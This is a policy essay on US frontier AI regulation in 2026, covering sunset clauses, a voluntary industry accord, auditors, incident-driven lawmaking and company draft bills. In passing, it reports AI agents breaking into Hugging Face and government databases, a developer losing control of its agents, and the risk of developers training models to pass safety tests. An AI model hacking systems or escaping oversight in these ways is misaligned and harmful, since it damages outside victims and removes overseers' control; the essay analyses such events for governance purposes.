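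Romano's criticism applies much more to mandatory audits than to incident reporting. Audits are a ready-made remedy, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that relied entirely on audits could give the public false confidence. Incident reporting would supply the kind of evidence that Romano found Congress ignored or lacked.

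### Sunset clauses

One possible compromise is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Congress can then act during the alarm and reconsider afterwards. Romano proposed automatic reviews of this kind for financial laws in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Coffee's theory predicts that such reviews will favour the industry, because lobbyists will still be following the issue after the public has lost interest.

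Suppose Congress passes a law without knowing whether it will work. The law is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 6 units of harm a year. If nobody repeals it, its expected value over ten years is 20 units (half of 100 minus half of 60).

Now suppose the law expires after three years and Congress renews it only if it works. Its average value rises to 41, because the harm stops after the third year. But if the industry can block the renewal of even a good law, the value falls to 6. With these numbers, a sunset clause beats a permanent law only if a law that works has more than a 40 per cent chance of renewal.

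Past sunsets have mostly followed the balance of organised interests:

- The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 16 of its surveillance provisions had an expiry date in 2005. Security agencies wanted to keep them, and in 2006 Congress made 14 permanent.
- The 1994 ban on assault weapons expired after ten years. Gun owners' groups opposed it, and Congress did not renew it.
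- A 1998 law stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The industry liked it, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016.

The sunset clause on section 215 of the PATRIOT Act worked as Romano would hope. The government had used the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The section lapsed in June 2015, and Congress revived it the next day in a law that ended bulk collection. The deadline forced Congress to decide, but by then Snowden's leak had made the public angry again.

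An AI law might be safer if it required a review after two or three years but stayed in force unless Congress voted to change it. The review would produce the evidence Romano wants, and opponents could not end the law by doing nothing. But a bad law would also stay in place if Congress could not agree on how to fix it.

Romano also wanted regulators to be able to waive rules so that they could learn from small experiments. The SANDBOX Act, a bill Cruz introduced in September 2025, would similarly let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. But Romano meant waivers to soften a law that Congress had already passed in response to a crisis, and there is still no general federal AI safety law.

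### The accord of 29 September 2026

The US government chose a voluntary agreement. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. The two-page text is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

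*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, addresses cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor also assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards.

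The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they would need access to one another's models to find them. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has done with privacy policies. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise this general, and Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing.

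People's opinions of the accord followed their views of regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". They also point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, as Anthropic and OpenAI had with outside evaluators.

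In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Their record gives some idea of what to expect from such promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. These scores could be too low, because a company may have done more than it disclosed. Even so, the scores varied widely, which is a problem for an approach meant to stop the least careful company.

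### The task force and the auditors

On the day of the signing, Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Five days later, he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by government officials (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one vice-chair is the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is sceptical of the companies' antitrust requests.

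The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Sacks, a prominent critic of the companies' proposals, co-chairs that council with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so he will help oversee much of the evidence.

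The task force also planned a system for developers to report breaches and other failures. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Officials were thus asking for reports, one of the things advocates want a statute to require, without the legal power to demand them.

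Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules and fines its members. But federal law requires most brokers to join it, and the SEC oversees its rules. Without a statute, an AI version could not stop a member from releasing a model, even by expelling it.

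The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

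The best thing about this arrangement is its speed. The companies should have auditors about three months after signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors will also start work a month before the standards are due, and each company will write its own standards and choose its own auditor.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI assessments, but Enron shows why the question matters. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for checking its accounts and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a great deal to lose by upsetting its client. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline accounting firms. No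 such board exists for AI auditors, and the task force cannot give one the same powers without a law.

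## Do incidents lead to laws?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud, but many disasters don't change the law. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997) studied why some do, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He used news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings to measure how much attention people paid to each event and what they wanted done about it.

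Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and officials learn of the event at about the same time, so no one can decide how to present it before others know.

### When disasters change the law

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had tried for fourteen years to pass a law on oil spills, but had largely failed because its members disagreed about whether federal law should override the states' liability rules. Television pictures of dying seabirds made further delay hard to defend. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the states' rules in place.

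The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 frightened at least as many people but changed less. Birkland attributes this partly to the accident's intangible effects and partly to the already highly polarised politics of nuclear power. Hardly any radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power thought the accident proved them right, while supporters pointed out that the safety systems had contained it. Regulators tightened their rules and the electricity companies set up their own safety institute, but Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

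Organised experts also matter. Engineers and seismologists work on earthquake safety between disasters, so they have proposals ready when one happens, and in 1977 Congress passed an earthquake law in response to disasters in Alaska and California. Hurricane safety had no comparable group of experts. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland lists the conditions that make change more likely: media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and ideas already worked out.

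Even when a disaster leads to a law, Congress may pass the wrong one. In a review of Birkland's book, Reiners (2007) explains that Birkland distinguishes policy change from learning, which happens only when officials use what a disaster revealed to design a better policy. After earthquakes and hurricanes, politicians gained more from paying for relief than from preventing damage. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal grants for preventing damage were less than 2 per cent of government spending on general disaster relief. A later study that Birkland cites found that prevention saved four dollars for every dollar spent.

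Successful prevention is also hard to defend politically. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. An earthquake near Seattle in 2001 did relatively little damage, and supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended it that year, arguing that it was ineffective, and the project was too new for anyone to prove that it worked.

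The attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to create the Department of Homeland Security and put FEMA inside it. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that this very large change was based on the wrong lesson, because the emergency services had performed reasonably well that day and the attacks gave little reason to reorganise them. Attention then moved from natural disasters to terrorism, which left the country less prepared for Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

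People can easily overestimate how often disasters produce laws, because they remember the ones that did. In an invented example, a stalled bill has a 5 per cent chance of passing in a quiet year and a 20 per cent chance in a year with a disaster. A disaster makes the law four times as likely, but the bill still fails in four out of five disaster years. If one year in ten has a disaster, most laws will still pass in quiet years because there are more quiet years.

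### Thalidomide and the bill that was already there

The clearest example of a disaster strengthening a pending bill comes from American drug regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the price of medicines in 1959. His 1961 bill would have required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and would have limited drug patents to lower prices. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee severely weakened the bill, with help from President John F. Kennedy's officials.

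On 15 July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in other countries had taken it for morning sickness, and it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Fewer than 20 of these children were American, although the company that wanted to sell the drug had given doctors more than two million tablets to try on patients.

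Kennedy then asked for a stronger bill. Congress restored the requirement to prove effectiveness and passed the bill unanimously in both houses. He signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

Part of the 1962 law addressed the weakness that had nearly let thalidomide onto the US market. Until then, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey had held thalidomide back by repeatedly asking for more information. The new law required the FDA's approval before any sale. But the law's effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Kefauver had wanted that requirement for other reasons. The disaster brought him the votes for it, but not for his patent provisions, which Congress dropped.

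Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Others have disputed his estimates, and most rich countries now normally require proof that a drug is effective.

Much the same had happened a generation earlier. A drug safety bill had been before Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture, and no law required a test. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to test for safety.

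| Event | Proposals already waiting | Harm | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A drug safety bill from 1933 | More than 100 deaths | Passed a law in about 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver's bill from 1961 | Severe birth defects, mostly abroad | Passed a law in under 3 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Rival bills to halt new reactors or to license them faster | No clear harm to health | Passed no comparable law |
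| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Oil spill bills going back 14 years | Visible damage to a long coastline | Passed a law in about 17 months |

In all three successful cases, somebody had a bill ready and the harm was easy to see and to blame on someone. Four well-known cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that early December 2026, five months after the first major break-in by AI models, is too soon to conclude that the year's incidents failed to produce a law.

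### The incidents of 2026

The year's first major alarm came in April, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, not because of an accident. In June Amodei cited Mythos to argue for mandatory testing of models and the power to block them. Trump signed his executive order on voluntary access to new models the same month.

The government soon went further than its order. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the government intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fears of cyberattacks drove both interventions. The administration still publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", but officials privately admitted that they could not leave the companies entirely alone. Within the same five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google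 DeepMind each published a plan for regulation.

The executive branch responded quickly to these events, which it could do without Congress. This made a law less urgent, since officials had shown that they could hold up a model, but it also strengthened the case for one, because nobody outside the government knew what would trigger the next intervention. Hawley made this argument in September. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

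In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Unlike the release of Mythos, this incident had an outside victim. AI companies disclosed more incidents over the following weeks, and by late September Roll Call described news of models hacking into government databases as increasingly common. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September. A resignation does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it has no victim and leaves no damage to inspect, but it can add to the alarm from other events.

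People used the incidents to support very different proposals:

- Sanders and Casar cited OpenAI's loss of control over its agents when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence.
- Amodei cited an attack by OpenAI's agents in his essay on pacing.
- The advocates' coalition used companies' secrecy about such incidents to argue that government should write the standards.
- Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to the companies' recent disclosures when he spoke for Warner's bill.

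None of these proposals had become law by early December. Kingdon's account predicts that advocates will attach their proposals to a new problem, because they already have their solutions when it arises. Kefauver had an easier task in 1962 because his was the main drug bill before Congress, so people outraged about thalidomide had only one obvious bill to support.

### Why a break-in is unlike an oil spill

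The incidents of 2026 also fit Birkland's definition badly in one respect, because the public and officials learned of them when the companies told them, rather than as they happened. In one case, OpenAI itself took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. An AI company therefore has some control over when a focusing event occurs, and it may be asking for a law at the same time.

Voluntary disclosure could distort the debate over regulation in either direction. A company that wants regulation draws attention to its proposals by disclosing an incident promptly, while one that opposes regulation has a reason to keep quiet. The company that discloses the most may also look the most dangerous. Requiring companies to report incidents would reduce these problems.

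The harm was also hard to see, because a break-in doesn't cause visible damage as an oil spill does, and most people have never heard of Hugging Face. Politicians who already doubted the danger had little reason to change their minds. In mid-September Johnson said that the industry's warnings about humanity's survival were overstated, and Trump called the issue a "hoax", Roll Call reported. In this respect 2026 was closer to Three Mile Island than to the Exxon Valdez, since people could interpret the same event to fit what they already believed.

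A slower crisis may be a better comparison for AI as a whole. *During Disaster* (2021), which Birkland co-wrote, points out that COVID-19 lacked many features of a focusing event, though few people would deny that it was a crisis. It was not sudden, and experts had expected something like it. Researchers had likewise warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control. If the risk keeps growing through a series of incidents, each only slightly worse than the last, there may never be a single moment when Congress has to decide.

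### The Senate talks

The Senate's main AI safety bill predated the incidents. Thune and Klobuchar had moved a bill on AI innovation and accountability through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, and the 2026 talks built on it. Cruz, the committee's chairman, was working with them on the new version.

Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold described a "rocky road ahead". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had made her concerns public. Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to a law in 2026.

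Cantwell was not taking part in the negotiations, though she had given feedback earlier. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz and the administration wanted to override state laws. The duty of care that negotiators were discussing did not settle this dispute, and neither side had much reason to compromise before an election.

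By 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, the Republican leaders were lowering expectations for the bill. Thune said he would see whether it got "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote, and pointed to the short time left and to other priorities. Senators were plainly worried, but they had not changed their priorities. Solender's Axios headline that week described an "AI panic" on Capitol Hill, yet several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on the 15th.

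The House was no closer to passing AI legislation. Some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson thought that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The most comprehensive House bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had support in both parties, but some Democrats and safety advocates disliked its clause suspending state laws on AI development for three years.

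*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers within each party were "all over the map". Party leaders therefore could not simply have ordered their members to agree.

The talks were at a standstill on 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had both ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session.

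Warner asked for unanimous consent to his own bill the same day. He called it "as pared down as possible" and said that every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought they needed to act. Cruz objected. He was worried about the safety board's authority and about state laws, he wanted a role for "independent judges", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

Even if Cruz had not objected, the bill would still have had to get through the House, where Johnson would not commit to any legislation, and then past a president who opposed it. Outside the White House that afternoon, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only that members would "further deliberate". He could now point people who wanted a law to the accord that Trump and the companies had signed that day.

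An objection to unanimous consent does not kill a bill. Warner could still seek a committee vote or ask again before January.

### The election and the bills of December

Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship in January because Democrats won the November election. Cantwell, whose objections slowed the talks in September, is next in line by seniority and may therefore decide which bill the committee considers in 2027. Republicans who wanted to override state laws in exchange for a duty of care probably had a better chance of getting that deal before the election.

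In late September, Warner could not get a much simpler bill past one objection. By early December, Congress was considering three bills with blocking power. No new members had arrived yet, so it was the sitting members who had changed their proposals, presumably because they expected a different majority to take them up.

*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that attributed slow progress on AI legislation to procedure and to rivalry between committees that each wanted to lead. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed a select committee on AI with power to subpoena executives. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their first-day agenda.

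Obernolte and Trahan also released a revised outline of their bill. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings can supply the evidence that a later law needs, as Kefauver's did, but they are much easier to arrange than a law is to pass. A Democratic majority can hold them without the president's agreement.

### Which stream was missing

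The problem stream, one of Kingdon's three, was clearly present in September 2026. Warner could reasonably say that almost everyone he spoke to wanted to do something.

Solutions were also available, but there were too many competing proposals. They included the Thune–Klobuchar talks, Warner's bill, Kennedy's kill switch, the Obernolte–Trahan bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme and the Sanders–Casar ban. Another kill-switch bill, introduced in the House by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Kingdon warned that a policy window can close because no single proposal emerges, and that partly happened here.

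The main gap was in the politics stream. The public favoured safety rules, but the president and the Speaker did not, and either could block a bill that had every other advantage. Even if senators had agreed on one text, both obstacles would have remained.

An earlier AI law partly supports this judgement. Cruz and Klobuchar also sponsored the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Teenage victims of fake images had campaigned for it, and Melania Trump, the president's wife, publicly supported it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May. The same two senators failed in September 2026 on a subject the president called a hoax. His opposition may not explain the whole difference, because the earlier law was much narrower and hardly affected the frontier developers.

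The history of drug law supports the same conclusion. In the spring of 1962, Kefauver had a problem to solve, a bill and a large Democratic majority, but he was still losing. That changed in August, when Kennedy decided he wanted the bill. Thalidomide mattered largely because it changed the president's mind. By December 2026, no incident that year had made Trump want a statute, though the incidents had evidently affected what his administration did, since his officials had quietly held up models and set up a reporting system.

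The committee chairs and leaders coming in after the November election want a law, but Trump can still veto one.

### Did elections and polls matter more than incidents?

The incidents may have had little effect, and legislators may have been responding mainly to voters. The stronger bills appeared after the November election, not after the July disclosure. Newsweek quotes Sanders as saying that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" and that senators were beginning to wake up. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

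But the election does not clearly show that voters wanted frontier models regulated. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. According to WilmerHale, candidates who did raise it talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These concerns have little to do with models breaking into other companies' computers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while those favouring safety rules had done well. Those results may have influenced legislators even if few voters chose a candidate because of AI.

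Public opinion is an even weaker explanation. In a 2023 survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, most Americans already said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Distrust that was widespread by then cannot easily explain why bills became tougher at the end of 2026.

American gun law shows that a terrible event and strong public support may not be enough to pass a law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a bipartisan amendment to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Opponents were well organised, and enough senators thought that voting yes would hurt them more than voting no.

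The timing in 2026 suggests that the companies' own warnings also influenced Congress. Congress did not act quickly after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, partly because of the August recess. Interest rose sharply in the second week of September, after Lehane's post and Amodei's essay, and Roll Call attributed lawmakers' concern to "recent dire warnings from industry". An executive who says his own industry is dangerous probably gets more attention than a technical disclosure. But Amodei relied on an incident to make his argument, so the effects of incidents and warnings are difficult to separate.

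The incidents seem to have influenced what the bills contained more than the election did. Warner's bill included deadlines for reporting security incidents, and several others would have let companies or officials shut a model down. These provisions are natural responses to models that got out of control, but less obvious responses to voters worried about their jobs or electricity bills. The election had more effect on which bills had a chance of passing. If Democrats had lost, Cruz would have kept his committee, and the negotiators would probably have gone back to a duty of care combined with preemption.

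The next Congress should provide a better test. If it passes a safety law in the first half of 2027 without a serious new incident, the change of majority will be the more likely cause. If Trump vetoes such a bill and then signs a similar one after a disaster, the law will have resulted from the disaster, because the change of majority alone was not enough.

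## What the companies ask the law to contain

Anyone drafting an AI bill in 2027 can start from texts the companies have already written. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that Lehane later recommended to Congress, appeared on 2 June. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay on policy. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum. Two weeks later, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry. OpenAI extended its plan in Lehane's September post, and Anthropic turned its framework into the draft bill that leaked in October.

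| | OpenAI | Anthropic (June) | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the rules cover** | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Developers that pass both a computing threshold and a revenue or spending threshold | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Countries and companies that take part |
| **Who sets the standard** | CAISI, working with developers | Each developer for its own safety framework; an agency for evaluators | The standards body | The forum |
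| **Who tests** | CAISI before release; certified assessors at intervals | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not stated |
| **Blocking power** | None | Yes, in one of several possible forms | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Not stated |
| **What developers must report** | Test results, incidents, progress towards self-improving AI | Risk reports every six months; incidents within 15 days | Nothing compulsory at first | Not stated |
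| **Penalties** | "Enforceable consequences" | Civil fines that rise with revenue | None stated | Loss of access to the technology |
| **Left open** | The threshold, the testing deadline, the penalties | The form of blocking power, the size of fines | When testing becomes compulsory, and under what law | Almost everything a statute would need |

Altman was writing a newspaper article rather than a bill, which explains most of the gaps in his column.

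### Which companies the rules would cover

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

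California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. When Anthropic endorsed that law in 2025, it called the figure an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Officials can check a computing threshold fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The framework allows for this by suggesting that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

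The money test leaves a narrower gap than the revenue threshold in the audit example, because heavy research spending also counts. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would be exempt only until its research budget passed $1 billion.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis preferred to measure ability directly. His proposed standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly, and any model that scored above the chosen thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". This would catch a cheap model with dangerous skills, which Anthropic's rules could miss, but a developer could not be sure whether the rules covered its model until it had trained and tested it. Hassabis expected companies to want the label, and told Axios that it would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may be true while reviews are voluntary, but once a failed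 test keeps a product off the market, some developers will prefer to score just below the thresholds.

OpenAI named no threshold. Its blueprint covers "the most capable frontier models", and Lehane's September post narrowed this only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She pointed out that OpenAI's promise not to burden start-ups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI had settled neither.

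### Who writes the tests and who runs them

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution, with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI has enough staff, it would evaluate every top model before public release. Each large developer would also hire an outside auditor once a year, and organisations certified by CAISI would conduct separate, periodic technical assessments.

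The annual audit would check only whether a company had met the law's requirements and followed its own safety framework. Khan notes that it would not test whether the company's public reports were complete or whether it had redacted too much. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The periodic technical assessments would be more revealing, because they would cover models that a company uses internally and its progress towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI.

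Anthropic's evaluator would have a broader job than OpenAI's auditor. Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to engage at least one outside organisation and give it the full risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating where it disagreed with the company. The difference between auditing a company's procedures and judging its models has also caused disagreement at the state level. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

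In June Anthropic worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that developers could pay into a common fund. Its October bill had much weaker protection. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract.

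Khan asks why Congress should rely on private assessors at all. The government uses them to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so officials could do the work directly and, unlike private assessors, would not depend on the companies for fees. Her objection also applies to Anthropic's plan, although Anthropic wrote that a government agency would "ideally" be able to do the evaluator's job. The difficulty is paying expert staff. A House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan thinks salaries would strain that budget more than computing would.

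OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its testing methods with AI developers, using measurements the developers supply. Khan considers this the blueprint's most lasting source of influence, because whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. She says a neutral law that rests on the industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

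Hassabis partly anticipated this problem. The standards body he proposed would consult the laboratories at first and later write secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

### Who could stop a release

In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes, but "not approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

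Khan calls this the point where "mandatory" comes closer to "advisory". She thinks publicity and later liability might be enough for most risks but would come too late for the worst ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule makes the problem worse because it removes the check just when officials are busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish four evaluations a month and has a one-month deadline for each. If five developers each submit two models at once, six of the ten reach the public without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. With one extra month and no new submissions, CAISI would finish eight of the ten.

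OpenAI had a reasonable case for denying CAISI blocking power. The agency was small and its methods were new, and a regulator should not be able to ban a product it cannot yet test competently. But this is a reason to give CAISI that power later, which OpenAI did not propose.

Lehane's September post did not change OpenAI's written position. He still presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and he did not repeat or withdraw its rejection of blocking power. But he went further on slowing development. In June OpenAI wanted CAISI to give policymakers the information they would need to decide on the pace, while Lehane wanted governments to set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop". Such bars would have little effect unless someone could enforce them, and he committed only OpenAI to stopping.

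OpenAI's conduct that month suggests it was more flexible, because it was the strongest supporter of Senate talks on a draft that included a blocking power. A company can support negotiations without supporting every clause, so this shows at most that OpenAI was willing to accept a blocking power it had not asked for.

Anthropic took a stronger position in June, though a less definite one than many people thought. Amodei wrote in an essay that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. Axios summed this up as a federal agency able to block a release "from Day 1", but the framework published with the essay gave policymakers a range of options, including beginning with a "lighter-touch model".

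One of those options would let an agency act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The first three matter because they would let officials act against a company for withholding information from its evaluator, without having to prove that a model was dangerous. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require it to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction could be dangerous, because an agency that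 learned of a threat from secret intelligence might have to wait for an evaluator to discover it.

The October bill fell at the narrow end of this range. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill left out automated AI research, the fourth danger on Anthropic's June list. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who could halt the model for 45 days.

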